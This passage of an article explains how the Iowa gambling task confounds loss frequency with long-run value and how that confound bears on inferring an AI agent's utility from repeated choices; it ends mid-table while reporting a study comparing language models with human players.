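# The Iowa Gambling Task's Frequency Confound and the Inference of an AI Agent's Utility from Repeated Choices

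## The Iowa gambling task and the reading of preferences from repeated choices

In the Iowa gambling task, a player draws cards, one at a time, from four decks and wins or loses money on each card. Two of the decks lose money over many draws and two make money, but nobody tells the player which. Researchers at the University of Iowa devised the task in the early 1990s to study patients with damage to the front of the brain, and it became one of the standard tests of human decision-making. For years, psychologists interpreted a preference for the profitable decks as a sign that the player cared about long-run value. Later experiments weakened that interpretation. The profitable decks also lose less often, so a player who only counts losses can make many of the same choices.

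AI research now relies on a similar inference. An evaluator who wants to know what an AI agent values can let it choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and infer its preferences from the choices. No published paper seems to argue directly about whether the problem with the Iowa task carries over to AI agents, so anyone who wants to weigh the question has to assemble the competing views from findings published for other purposes.

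### The original experiment

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) wanted a laboratory test for an impairment that existing tests missed. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept a normal intellect but repeatedly made choices against their own interest. The model case, a man known as E.V.R., had perfect scores on a card-sorting test and solved verbal problems about social life as well as healthy people did, yet outside the laboratory he did not learn from his mistakes.

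In the task, the player is given four decks that look alike and a $2,000 loan of play money. The experimenter tells the player to make as much profit as possible, allows switching decks at any time, and does not mention that the game stops after 100 cards. Every card from deck A or B pays $100, and every card from deck C or D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, and the player cannot predict when it will come or how large it will be.

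| Deck | Reward per card | Penalties in ten cards | Sum of penalties | Net result of ten cards | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 | −$25 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 | +$25 |

The last column gives each deck's expected value, which is its average payoff over many draws. This equals the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In deck B, nine cards in ten pay $100, and the tenth pays $100 but carries a $1,250 penalty, for a net loss of $1,150. The expected value is therefore 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,150 = −25. For deck D, the same calculation gives 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 = +25.

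The penalties follow a fixed order, which Chiu and Lin (2007) reprint card by card in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* Deck B pays $100 eight times in a row before its first penalty, whereas deck A's first penalty comes on the third card. Half of deck C's penalties are $50, so they cancel the reward on the same card.

Bechara and colleagues compared 44 healthy adults with E.V.R., six patients with similar damage, and nine patients with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players tried all four decks, returned to A and B for a while, and then gradually shifted to C and D. E.V.R. and the six similar patients also tried all four decks first, but they kept returning to A and B. The nine patients with other lesions played like the healthy group, which made brain damage in general an unlikely cause. Healthy players improved when they repeated the task, but E.V.R.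 did not, even though he played again a month later, a day after that, and once more after six months.

Each player's net score over the hundred choices is the number of cards taken from the two good decks minus the number from the two bad decks, (C + D) − (A + B). It runs from −100 to +100, and a player who takes sixty cards from the good decks and forty from the bad ones scores +20.

Bechara and colleagues considered three explanations for why patients kept choosing decks that lost money: an excessive pull towards reward, an indifference to punishment, and an indifference to future consequences of either kind. To choose among these, they reversed the schedule so that the punishment came immediately and the reward came later. In those results, unpublished at the time, the immediate punishment swayed the patients more than the delayed reward did. This fits neither of the first two explanations,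 so the team settled on the third, which they called "myopia" for the future. They described healthy players as able to sense which decks would pay in the long run but unable to calculate it. Even a group with superior memory and IQ, whom the researchers asked to think aloud and keep track of the penalties, could not give figures for the decks' net results.

The interpretation of patients' choices thus depends on an interpretation of healthy people's choices that has proved weak. *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task*, a 2013 literature review and analysis of eight data sets, found that healthy players often prefer decks with infrequent losses, including deck B, which loses money overall. Chiu and Lin found that deck C loses its appeal once its frequent losses become visible.

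### The task as a bandit problem

Computer scientists would recognise the four decks as a multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) sets out the basic version, in which an algorithm picks one of several "arms" in each round and collects a reward drawn from that arm's fixed distribution. The algorithm is not given the distributions and gets feedback only on the arm it picked, so it has to use some rounds to explore what the arms pay and the rest to exploit what it has found. In a broader sense that covers psychology experiments, a bandit task is any repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser does not know at first and learns from feedback.

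The Iowa task mostly fits this description, with three exceptions. The cards come in a preset order, not at random. *Reexamining the validity and reliability of the clinical version* (2013) describes the version that clinicians use, in which the bad decks also become $150 worse with every ten cards and the good decks $25 better, so the payoffs drift during play. Players are also told in advance, in the instructions that Chiu and Lin reproduce, that some decks are worse than others and that they can win by avoiding the worst.

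Bandit theorists measure success by regret, the expected reward a player loses by not always choosing the best arm. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) writes it as a sum over the arms, multiplying the gap between each arm's mean and the best mean by the number of times the player chose that arm. With the original Iowa payoffs, cards average −$25 in decks A and B and +$25 in decks C and D, so each card from A or B adds $50 to the regret and each card from C or D adds nothing. A player with net score *N* has taken (100 − *N*)/2 cards from A and B, so the regret is 25 × (100 − *N*) dollars.

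The net score is regret on a different scale. It measures the player's performance in expected points, and very different choices can produce the same score. Fifty cards from B and fifty from D give a net score of zero. So do twenty-five cards from each deck, the average result of choosing at random.

### Points, utility and the learning rule

A record of such choices depends on the points, the agent's utility and its learning rule. The points are the task's rewards, which the experimenter sets. Utility is the value the agent places on each outcome when choosing, and it can differ from the points: a player may mind losing $100 far more than she enjoys winning $100. The learning rule is how the agent uses past outcomes to make its next choice, including how far back it looks. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* calls the formal counterpart of this rule a "strategy", which takes the history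 of past pulls and rewards and returns the next arm to pull.

Psychologists who model these tasks usually split the learning rule into a part that updates expectations and a part that uses them to choose an option. *How the threat of losses makes people explore more* follows this scheme, and its baseline model assumes that utility equals the money won or lost. Where that assumption fails, researchers have to infer people's hidden preferences from their choices.

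A model that Yechiam, Busemeyer and colleagues (2004), in *Using Cognitive Models to Map Relations between Neuropsychological Disorders*, applied to the Iowa task shows the parts at work. First the player evaluates the card just drawn:

*v* = *W* × win − (1 − *W*) × loss

Here *W* lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of gains against losses. It belongs to utility. Next the player revises the expectation *E* attached to that deck:

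new *E* = old *E* + φ × (*v* − old *E*)

The learning rate φ also lies between 0 and 1. A high φ means strong recency, with the latest outcomes counting for much more than earlier ones. The probability of choosing a deck is exp(θ*E*) for that deck divided by the sum of exp(θ*E*) over all four. When θ is high, the player nearly always takes the deck with the highest expectation, and when it is near zero, the choices are close to random.

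A small example shows why the share of choices cannot separate these parts. Take only decks B and D, and imagine two artificial players.

- The forgetful player values points and nothing else. It knows that B pays $100 a card and D pays $50, but any penalty drops out of its memory after four more cards. It draws from B until B's penalty strikes, takes four cards from D, and returns to B. A penalty comes on average once in ten cards from B, so B's share is 10/14, or 71%.
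- The gain-weighted player remembers everything and has learned the average gains and losses of both decks exactly. It gives gains four times the weight of losses (*W* = 0.8). Deck B is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 125 = 55 to it, and deck D is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 25 = 35. With θ at about 0.046, it too chooses B 71% of the time.

Both players have a net score of about −43 over a hundred cards. An evaluator who saw only the share of cards drawn from each deck might conclude that both players like big rewards and disregard losses. This would be wrong about the forgetful player, whose utility is exactly its points. The evaluator could identify the forgetful player from the order of the draws, because that player leaves deck B only after a penalty, but the shares don't include the order.

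Yechiam and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They compared the model's estimates for several clinical groups, each with its own control group, and found that poor play had different sources. Long-term cocaine users gave more weight to gains, cannabis users gave more weight to recent outcomes, and people with Parkinson's disease gave more weight to losses. Patients with ventromedial damage, the group for which the Iowa team had built the task, differed from healthy people mainly in giving more weight to recent outcomes, and their choices were also more erratic. Bechara and colleagues had attributed these patients' poor play to how they respond to future consequences. On Yechiam and colleagues' account, much of it comes from how the patients use past outcomes, but both explanations fit the same card choices.

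The accuracy of such estimates depends on the model used to produce them. Worthy, Pang and Byrne (2013), in *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation*, point out that some popular models use a single term for both sticking with a deck and preferring the deck with the highest expected value. Nedaei Janbesaraei, Hadian Rasanan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns*, report that two decades of comparisons had not produced agreement on the best model. Their own comparison of six models, using data from 1,428 people, favoured one of the newest.

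A longer record of choices would not remove the need for such a model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy, meaning what the agent does in each situation. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, since one possible planner produces the observed policy no matter what the reward is. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because an agent that pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like one that has the opposite goal and always does what serves it worst, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

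No evaluator would take most of these planners seriously, and a planner includes more than a learning rule. The theorem still shows that choices yield a utility only when combined with an assumption about how the agent gets from utility to choice. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) posits the converse, that an observer who knows both the behaviour and the planner can deduce the preferences. That is plausible for any planner that responds to the reward, but not for the one in the one-line proof.

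### Hidden utility in an AI agent

An AI agent's hidden utility is an ordering of outcomes that its choices follow but that appears in neither its instructions nor its own statements. This definition does not require the agent to have feelings. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, likewise define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which lets them set aside the question of consciousness. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, give the formal condition. If an agent can compare any two outcomes, and never prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* but *z* to *x*, then numbers can represent its preferences, with the preferred outcome always getting the higher number.

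If a developer tells an agent to collect points, one arm might give ten points and then a long sorting job, while another gives eight points and asks for a metaphor. An agent that knows what both arms give and still keeps choosing eight points places some value on the work itself. The example is plausible, since Wang and colleagues found that language models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when the task was tedious. But the inference depends on the agent having learned what both arms give. If it had a bad run on the ten-point arm early on and has avoided that arm ever since, the same choices are no evidence that it likes metaphors.

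In bandit tasks, a utility also has to do more than rank outcomes. A ranking settles the choice when each option leads to one certain outcome, but a deck is a gamble. Everyone who prefers more money to less agrees that gaining $100 beats gaining $50 and that losing $1,150 is worse than losing $200, but that ranking does not decide between B and D. The decision depends on how much worse the larger loss is. The usual assumption is that a gamble's worth is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' worth, and an evaluator who adopts it has to estimate how much each outcome is worth as well as how the outcomes rank.

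In the Iowa task, an agent's sensitivity to the frequency of losses can come from its utility as well as from its learning rule. An agent for which all net gains are equally good and all net losses equally bad, whatever the amount, would rate deck B exactly as highly as deck D even with a perfect memory, because both decks win nine times in ten. Finding this sensitivity in an agent's choices therefore does not by itself show whether it comes from utility or learning.

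### Learned payoffs and described payoffs

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, distinguish decisions from description, in which people read the outcomes and their odds, from decisions from experience, in which they must learn these by trying the options. In one of their examples, people choose between an 80% chance of $4 and a sure $3. In an earlier study that described the two options, 20% of people took the gamble. In another, where people pressed two unmarked buttons and learned from the outcomes, 63% chose it.

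Hertwig and colleagues then gave six problems of this kind to 100 students. Half read the odds, while the others sampled from two buttons as often as they liked before making one choice for real payoffs. On the same gamble, now in points worth a little money, 36% of the readers took the risky option, compared with 88% of the samplers. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. The samplers chose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they were, a pattern known as underweighting of rare events. This was partly because they typically stopped after about 15 draws, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict. The two groups may have valued money in the same way, but an observer who inferred utility from the choices alone would have assigned them different utilities.

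Evaluations of AI agents divide along the same line. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, put five language models through a reworded Iowa task with altered payoffs, and compared them with 120 people and two standard bandit algorithms. The models had to find out what the decks paid by drawing from them. (The net score in that study is a difference between proportions, so it runs from −1 to +1.)

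Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, showed 23 models pairs of written outcomes from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked which state of the world each model would prefer. They repeated each pair many times to average out noise and the effect of the order of the options. The models received no rewards between questions, so they had nothing to learn from the repetition.

A choice can have real consequences without involving any learning. Wang and colleagues required each of their 20 models to carry out the task it picked, and *Social Priors* (2026) uses the same kind of forced choice. Because the model must act on its choice, the choice is more than a stated preference. The model also reads what both tasks are before choosing, so a run of unlucky draws can't distort the result. Such studies have other sources of error, including a strong tendency in several models to choose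 whichever option is in a particular position.

The Iowa confound therefore bears directly on evaluations in which the agent learns payoffs by trying the options. In these evaluations, how often an option loses affects what the agent expects from it, and the agent's earlier choices determine which payoffs it sees. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses an intermediate design. It gives language models a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, for instance fifteen results of $100 and five of $0, and asks them to choose. The model doesn't explore, so it can't abandon an option too early, but it still has to judge each option from a list of outcomes, and it can do that by counting the losses or by adding up the amounts.

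## How the frequency of losses passed for long-run value in human results

In principle, the Iowa task separates long-run value from the frequency of losses. The profitable deck C has as many penalties as the losing deck A, five in every ten cards, and the profitable deck D has as many as the losing deck B, one in every ten. A player who only disliked penalties would avoid A and C equally, choose B and D equally often, and finish with a net score of zero. On this reasoning, a positive net score had to reflect some sense of what the decks pay in the long run.

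The flaw is that decks A and C are balanced in penalties, and a penalty is not always a net loss. A player who turns a card that pays $50 and costs $50 has lost nothing. In *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*, Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2007) subtracted each penalty from the reward on the same card, and the two decks were no longer balanced.

### Deck C, card by card

Lin and colleagues call a card whose penalty cancels its reward a "standoff". Five of deck C's first ten cards are standoffs. Its later penalties include some of $25, which leave the player $25 better off, and some of $75, which leave the player $25 worse off. The first net loss in deck C is the thirteenth card. In the forty-card schedule that Chiu and Lin reprint, 25 of deck C's cards are net gains, 10 are standoffs and 5 are net losses of $25 each. Deck A has 20 net losses in its forty cards, ranging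 from $50 to $250.

| Deck | Net gains in ten cards | Standoffs | Net losses | Gains minus losses | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | −$25 |
| B | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | −$25 |
| C | 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 5 | +$25 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 1 | 8 | +$25 |

A player who takes ten cards from each bad deck loses six times, compared with 2.25 times for ten cards from each good deck. In *Immediate gain is long-term loss*, Chiu, Lin and colleagues (2008) conclude that a preference for the good decks doesn't show whether players wanted the higher average payoff or the rarer losses.

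Suppose an artificial player adds one point to a deck's score for every net gain and subtracts one for every net loss, ignoring the amounts. Over ten cards from each deck, the scores are 0 for A, 8 for B, 5 for C and 8 for D (the table's fifth column). If the player then chooses decks in proportion to their scores, it takes 8/21 of its cards from B, 5/21 from C, 8/21 from D and none from A. In a hundred-card game that is about 38, 24 and 38 cards, which gives a net score of (24 + 38) − (0 + 38) = +24. This player would rate deck B just as highly if the penalty were $10,000, so an evaluator would be wrong to interpret its +24 as concern for the long run.

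The counter's undeserved credit depends on how it turns scores into choices. If it always took the deck with the highest score, it would split its cards between B and D and have a net score of zero. If it counted gains and ignored losses, the scores would be 5, 9, 6.25 and 9, and proportional choice would give a net score of only about +4. The counter looks prudent because it keeps choosing deck C, which seldom loses and happens to make money.

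The analysis also assumes that players subtract the penalty from the reward. They might not, since the computer version announces the win before the loss, but some players clearly do. Chiu and Lin quote an earlier study by Maia and McClelland, in which one participant took 26 of 30 cards from deck C in the middle of the game. She said that her losses there were small and that wins and losses sometimes cancelled out. Her remark supports the standoff analysis, but Maia and McClelland also reported that most participants easily worked out that deck C made money overall. Someone who says "I usually win or stay even" may be counting how often they lose, or may have a fair idea of the deck's value.

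### Prominent deck B

If the frequency of losses guides people, deck B should be popular even though it loses money overall. For years, most published results could not show whether this was true, because researchers reported one total for the two good decks and one for the two bad decks. Chiu and colleagues note that only five of the 38 studies in an earlier review gave figures for all four decks. In all five, players took more cards from B than from A, and in four they took more from B than from C or D. This preference for a deck that loses money overall but has infrequent losses became known as the prominent deck B phenomenon.

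Lin and colleagues tested the frequency confound by splitting the task in two. One group of 24 adults played with two copies of deck A and two of deck C, and another 24 played with two copies of B and two of D. Everyone took a hundred cards, then played a second hundred after hearing that the rules had not changed. In the A–C game, value and frequency both favour deck C. In the B–D game, the frequencies are equal, so value is the only reason to prefer D.

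The A–C players began moving to deck C after about twenty cards, and 20 of the 24 finished the first run with a profit. The B–D players chose B and D about equally often in both runs, although they drew the $1,250 penalty an average of eight times over the two hundred cards. Only three of the 24 were ahead after the first run, and seven after the second. Their average losses were $492 and $575. Both results fit players who choose by how often a deck wins or loses, but only the A–C result fits players who choose by long-run value, at least if they had enough time to learn the values of B and D.

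### Sunken deck C

The A–C game does not show why people like deck C, because it beats deck A on both counts. Chiu and Lin therefore changed the payoffs so that deck C's five penalties in ten cards became five visible losses. Decks A and B paid $200 on a winning card, and C and D paid $100. Players lost $50 on each of deck C's five losing cards and between $50 and $450 on each of deck A's. Chiu and Lin adjusted the other penalties so that every deck kept its original average.

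In this version, the counting player gives scores of 0, 8, 0 and 8, so its net score drops from +24 to zero. A player who follows expected value has no reason to change its choices.

The 48 students who played the modified task followed the frequency of gains and losses much more than long-run outcome. They preferred decks B and D, and chose deck C about as rarely as deck A. An *F* value compares the variation in choices associated with a factor to the remaining variation, and a value around one or below means that the factor made no detectable difference. *F* was 0.35 for long-run outcome and 48.79 for gain-loss frequency. When the students played another hundred cards under the same rules, the values were 2.57 and 41.50. Asked afterwards how they would distribute 200 more cards, they still favoured B and D. Chiu and Lin named the result "sunken deck C".

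### When frequent gains lose money

In the standard task, the two good decks combined also lose less often than the two bad ones. Chiu and colleagues at Soochow University in Taipei built a task in which the good decks lose more often, so choosing by long-run value and choosing by loss frequency lead to opposite decks.

| Deck | Four cards in five | Every fifth card | Average per card |
|---|---|---|---|
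| A | +$200 | −$1,050 | −$50 |
| B | +$100 | −$650 | −$50 |
| C | −$200 | +$1,050 | +$50 |
| D | −$100 | +$650 | +$50 |

The 48 players of this Soochow gambling task preferred A and B, the decks that lose money overall (*F* = 26.41). After drawing from A or B, they chose one of those two decks again 65% of the time. After drawing from C or D, they chose about evenly between the two pairs. The researchers describe this as a "gain-stay, lose-randomize" strategy, in which players stay with their choice after a gain and choose at random after a loss.

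Most of the players were also wrong about which decks had earned them the most overall. When asked, 31 of the 48 named A and B, apparently because frequent small gains had left an impression of a large total. Many of them seem to have believed that they were choosing the profitable decks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knew what the decks were worth and liked frequent wins for their own sake.

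Two details show that the players were not choosing by the frequency of wins and losses alone. They took more cards from A than from B, although the two decks have the same average and win equally often, so A's larger ordinary gain must have influenced them. Their preference for the losing decks also weakened during the game, as their choices became more evenly spread over the four decks. They never came to prefer the profitable decks, but a hundred cards may have been too few.

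Lin, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Mirrored Prominent Deck B Phenomenon*, found a related pattern when they reversed every sign in the Iowa schedule. Deck B then loses $100 on nine cards in ten and wins $1,150 on the tenth, which makes it profitable. Players favoured the reversed deck A, which earns the same on average but wins on half its cards, and neglected the reversed deck B, though value also affected their choices.

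### Was the value of the decks too hard to learn?

The modified task that revealed sunken deck C equalised the frequencies, but it also made value harder to learn. Chiu and Lin raised the payoffs while keeping the averages fixed, which made the cards scatter more widely around those averages. Over the first ten cards, the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical card lies from its deck's average, rose from about $135 to $246 for deck A and from $25 to $75 for deck C, while the gap between the decks' averages stayed at $50 a card. Perhaps players stopped preferring C because they could no longer see that it paid more.

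A rough calculation gives an idea of how much harder. Imagine a player with perfect records who averages every card, and treat the cards as independent draws. With *n* cards from each of two decks, the standard error of the difference between the averages is √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/*n*), where σ₁ and σ₂ are the decks' standard deviations. A true gap of *d* dollars stands out from chance fairly reliably once it is twice the standard error, which requires

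*n* = 4(σ₁² + σ₂²)/*d*²

cards from each deck. For A and C in the original task this comes to 30 cards from each. In the modified task it is 106 from each, and the entire game lasts only a hundred cards.

By the same calculation, even a player who kept perfect records in the B–D game would need 234 cards from each deck to tell which is better, because deck B's rare but large penalty gives it a standard deviation of $375. The players drew about fifty from each per run. The comparison is hard even for a player who knows the size of every reward and penalty and has noticed that B and D lose equally often. Deck B is better if losses come less than once in twenty cards, and deck D is better if they come more often. The true rate is one in ten, so after fifty cards the player has to distinguish an average of five losses from an average of two and a half. The finding that people took B and D equally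 often is therefore weak evidence that they are indifferent to value.

*Gain-loss frequency and final outcome in the Soochow Gambling Task* (Lin, Chiu and Huang, 2009) comes close to testing this objection, although it had a different purpose. The study kept the frequencies of the Soochow task but gave the two frequently winning decks different averages, so that deck A lost $50 a card and deck B made $50. In a version with large payoffs, played by 24 students, both decks paid $200 on most cards, and on the others A cost $1,050 and B cost $550. In a version with small payoffs, played by another 24, both decks usually paid $100, but sometimes A cost $650 and B cost $150. The same formula gives the following figures for all these comparisons.

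| Comparison | Gap per card | Standard deviations | Cards needed from each deck | Did players come to prefer the better deck? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and C, original payoffs | $50 | $135, $25 | 30 | Yes |
| A and B, small-payoff Soochow version | $100 | $300, $100 | 40 | Yes, late in the game |
| A and C, modified payoffs | $50 | $246, $75 | 106 | No |
| A and B, large-payoff Soochow version | $100 | $500, $300 | 136 | No clear preference |
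| B and D, original payoffs | $50 | $375, $75 | 234 | No |

Players found the better deck when a hundred cards could plausibly reveal it, but mostly missed it otherwise. The first row is weak evidence by itself, because frequency also favours deck C there. The second row is stronger evidence, because B gradually overtook A even though the two decks win equally often in that game. Lin, Chiu and Huang suggested that smaller payoffs gave players more freedom to explore. A simpler possibility, given the figures, is that the better deck was easier to recognise.

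The pattern did not fully hold in *Is human decision making under ambiguity guided by loss frequency*, a 2012 study of children, adolescents and adults. The study used an adapted Soochow task whose frequently winning decks were about as hard to tell apart as those in the large-payoff version. Children and adolescents followed the frequency of losses alone. Adults chose the better deck when losses were rare, but not when they were frequent.

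The difficulty of learning the decks' values explains only half of the findings. That difficulty alone should leave players roughly indifferent between decks, but players of Chiu and Lin's modified task took many more cards from B and D than from A and C. In the Soochow task, players leaned towards the decks that lost money, and in both of the 2009 versions they strongly preferred A and B to C and D, even though deck C made money and deck A did not. The preset order may explain some of this early on, because deck B looks excellent until its late first penalty. But in the modified task the preference lasted through a second hundred cards. Frequent gains attract people in a way that noise in the averages doesn't fully explain. People may like winning, or they may learn in a way that gives rare losses too little weight.

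### More cards, better choices

If difficulty is part of the explanation, people should improve with practice, and there is evidence that they do. In *Reexamining the validity and reliability of the clinical version*, 72 students played the clinical form of the Iowa task three times, drawing a hundred cards each time.

| Run | Long-run value | Gain-loss frequency |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 45.17 |
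| Second | 28.30 | 28.44 |
| Third | 42.18 | 9.85 |

In the first run, loss frequency dominated the students' choices and long-run value had no detectable effect. By the third run, value was the stronger influence, and the students took significantly more cards from C and from D than from B. Frequency still affected their choices, since they took about nine more cards from B than from A.

Overman and Pierce (2013), in *Iowa Gambling Task with non-clinical participants*, also conclude that healthy people perform better with extra trials and with real cards. A study that stops after the usual hundred cards may therefore measure people's choices at the stage when the frequency of losses affects them most, so we can't conclude from it that they would never learn to take long-run value into account.

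The three-run study's result may depend on its use of the clinical version, where the gap in payoffs widens during each run and makes the difference in value easier to notice. There was no such reversal in the second run of Chiu and Lin's modified task, where the gap stayed at $50. Practice seems to help people find value when the difference is large enough to notice.

### How common the pattern is

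Bechara and colleagues' original results are the clearest evidence against the idea that players choose only by how often each deck loses. According to their graph, the 44 healthy players took about 14 cards from deck A, 16 from B, 35 from C and 35 from D. No rule based on frequency alone produces these numbers, because B and D both lose once in ten cards, yet players took more than twice as many cards from D. They also took almost as few from B as from A, which loses five times in ten. The numbers are what one would expect from people who had learned which decks make money.

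Later groups rarely showed this pattern. *Performance of healthy participants on the Iowa Gambling Task* tested three assumptions behind the usual interpretation: that healthy people learn to prefer the good decks, that they all play in much the same way, and that they explore first and then settle on the most profitable option. It found all three doubtful. Individuals chose very differently from one another, and they did not switch decks less often as the game went on. The 162 healthy people for whom the review had card-by-card data drew an average of 15, 35, 20 and 30 cards from decks A, B, C and D, for a net score of zero.

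Other data lie between these extremes. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) returned to the study that included the deck C enthusiast and counted the cards drawn from each deck. Maia and McClelland split their 40 participants into two groups. One group answered the Iowa team's open questions as they played, and the other filled in a detailed questionnaire that included a question about each deck's average result.

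| Players | A | B | C | D | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial counter, choosing in proportion | 0 | 38 | 24 | 38 | +24 |
| Healthy players in Bechara and colleagues | 14 | 16 | 35 | 35 | +40 |
| Maia and McClelland's players, open questions | 14 | 27 | 31 | 28 | +17 |
| Maia and McClelland's players, detailed questionnaire | 14.5 | 22 | 31 | 33 | +27 |
| Healthy players pooled in the 2013 review | 15 | 35 | 20 | 30 | 0 |

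The counter's +24 falls between the net scores of Maia and McClelland's two groups, so the net scores alone cannot show whether those people were counting losses. The number of cards taken from each deck shows, even without a fitted model of learning, that they were not only counting losses, because they took more cards from C than from B and the counter does the reverse. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* nonetheless interprets the results as support for gain-loss frequency, since both groups clearly preferred B to A. That comparison does favour frequency, but players in the group with the detailed questionnaire took significantly fewer cards from B than from D, which frequency cannot explain. The questionnaire may have contributed to this, since players who have to estimate each deck's average are likely to think about averages.

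The largest survey of the evidence, a cross-cultural review from 2020, found a prominent deck B in 58 of 86 studies. The studies came from sixteen countries and regions, which counts against an earlier suggestion that the preference reflects a particular culture's experience with money or gambling. But the review's criterion was lenient, requiring only that healthy players took at least 25 cards from deck B, the number that random choice would give. Many of the 58 groups took even more cards from D, and across all the data D was the most popular deck by a significant margin. B and D win and lose equally often, so the extra cards for D must come from some sensitivity to the amounts. In the remaining 28 studies, deck B either fell below the criterion or met it in only some conditions.

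This ordering does not hold in every study. *Iowa Gambling Task performance in individuals with schizophrenia*, a 2024 study, found that patients took about eight more cards from B than from C, and slightly more from B than from D. They also took about five more from C than from A, as expected from both long-run value and the standoff analysis.

The Iowa test's manual sets a higher limit for deck B than for deck A. *Reexamining the validity and reliability of the clinical version* reports that, in the manual's norms for people with a college education, taking more than 22 cards from deck A is a sign of poor decision-making, but the limit for deck B is 38. The norms also require at least 13 cards from C and 20 from D. The counter's record of 0, 38, 24 and 38 cards from decks A to D would pass on every deck.

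### Separating the two sensitivities by distraction

Another group of experimenters tried to separate the influence of loss frequency from that of long-run value by giving players a second task during the game. They reasoned that players might effortlessly form a rough impression of how often a deck loses, but would need attention and memory to estimate what it pays.

In *Dissociable processes underlying decisions in the Iowa Gambling Task* (Stocco, Fum and Napoli, 2009), 152 students drew 100 cards in the clinical version of the task, then another 20 with the results hidden. During the first phase, the second, both or neither, they also heard a number every two or three seconds and pressed a key to classify it as odd or even. The paper calculates two indices from their card choices. The payoff index is the ordinary net score, and the frequency index, (B + D) − (A + C), rises when players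 choose decks that lose rarely.

Students who were not distracted in the first phase averaged 13.3 on the payoff index, while distracted students averaged −1.7. The frequency index was practically the same in both groups. It did change with recent outcomes, averaging 29.8 after a win and 14.2 after a loss, whereas the payoff index did not change significantly. Distraction only in the second phase, when the results were hidden and there was nothing more to learn, affected neither index. People apparently need attention to learn what the decks pay, but not to act on what they have learned.

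Deck C's rare losses can raise the payoff index, a weakness it shares with every net score. But if the students had earned their net score by counting losses, the distraction could have lowered it only by disturbing the count, which should have lowered the frequency index too. The frequency index did not fall, so part of the undistracted students' net score probably came from an effortful sensitivity to value. Comparing the two indices gives better evidence of that sensitivity than the net score alone.

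Hawthorne and Pierce (2015), in *Disadvantageous Deck Selection in the Iowa Gambling Task*, tested 60 students with the original payoffs. Half of them heard a number every four seconds and clicked a counter whenever it contained the digit 3. As in the study by Stocco and colleagues, the distracted players had a lower payoff index than the undistracted ones, but they also had a higher frequency index, where Stocco and colleagues had found no difference. They took more cards from deck B, the only deck on which the two groups differed significantly. In the last twenty cards, the undistracted players turned mainly to deck C, while the distracted players continued to rely on the frequency of losses.

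Distraction might have done this without affecting anyone's sense of value. If busy players stopped subtracting penalties from rewards, deck C's standoffs would feel like losses. The artificial counter would then give C a score of zero, and the counter's net score would fall while its frequency index rose, the pattern Hawthorne and Pierce report. This explanation is less likely because their screen showed a running total after every card, so players did not have to subtract. The drop in payoff sensitivity is also the less secure of their findings. It appeared across whole games, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant when they divided the game into blocks of twenty cards (*p* = 0.33), whereas the difference in frequency sensitivity remained.

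## The view that the warning applies because short memory can look like a preference

The distraction experiments suggest that distracted and attentive players can want the same thing and still choose different decks, because they have learned different things. A language model with a short memory could mislead an evaluator much as the forgetful player of decks B and D did. The few recent results in its memory will usually include no rare loss, so the evaluator might report that the model tolerates rare losses even if it values every point equally.

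### A hundred choices between the same two options

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave people and two language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the same repeated choice. The players chose between options A and B a hundred times and had to learn the payoffs from feedback. After each round they saw what their option had paid and what the other would have paid, so they kept learning about both.

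In Task 1, option A always gave 0 points. Option B added 1 point with probability 0.9 and otherwise subtracted 10, so its expected value was 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1. Task 2 reversed the signs, so option B usually subtracted 1 point but added 10 one time in ten, for an expected value of +0.1. A player who maximizes expected value should choose A in Task 1 and B in Task 2.

Each model played each task in two formats, with 40 separate runs in each format. In the chat format, the earlier rounds were the earlier messages of the conversation. In the list format, every new prompt also listed all past choices with both outcomes. The 110 human players each played one task, and the points they earned raised their chance of a small bonus.

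| Player | Task 1: chose the risky option | Task 2: chose the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, list | 74% | 16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, chat | 85% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini, list | 90% | 33% |
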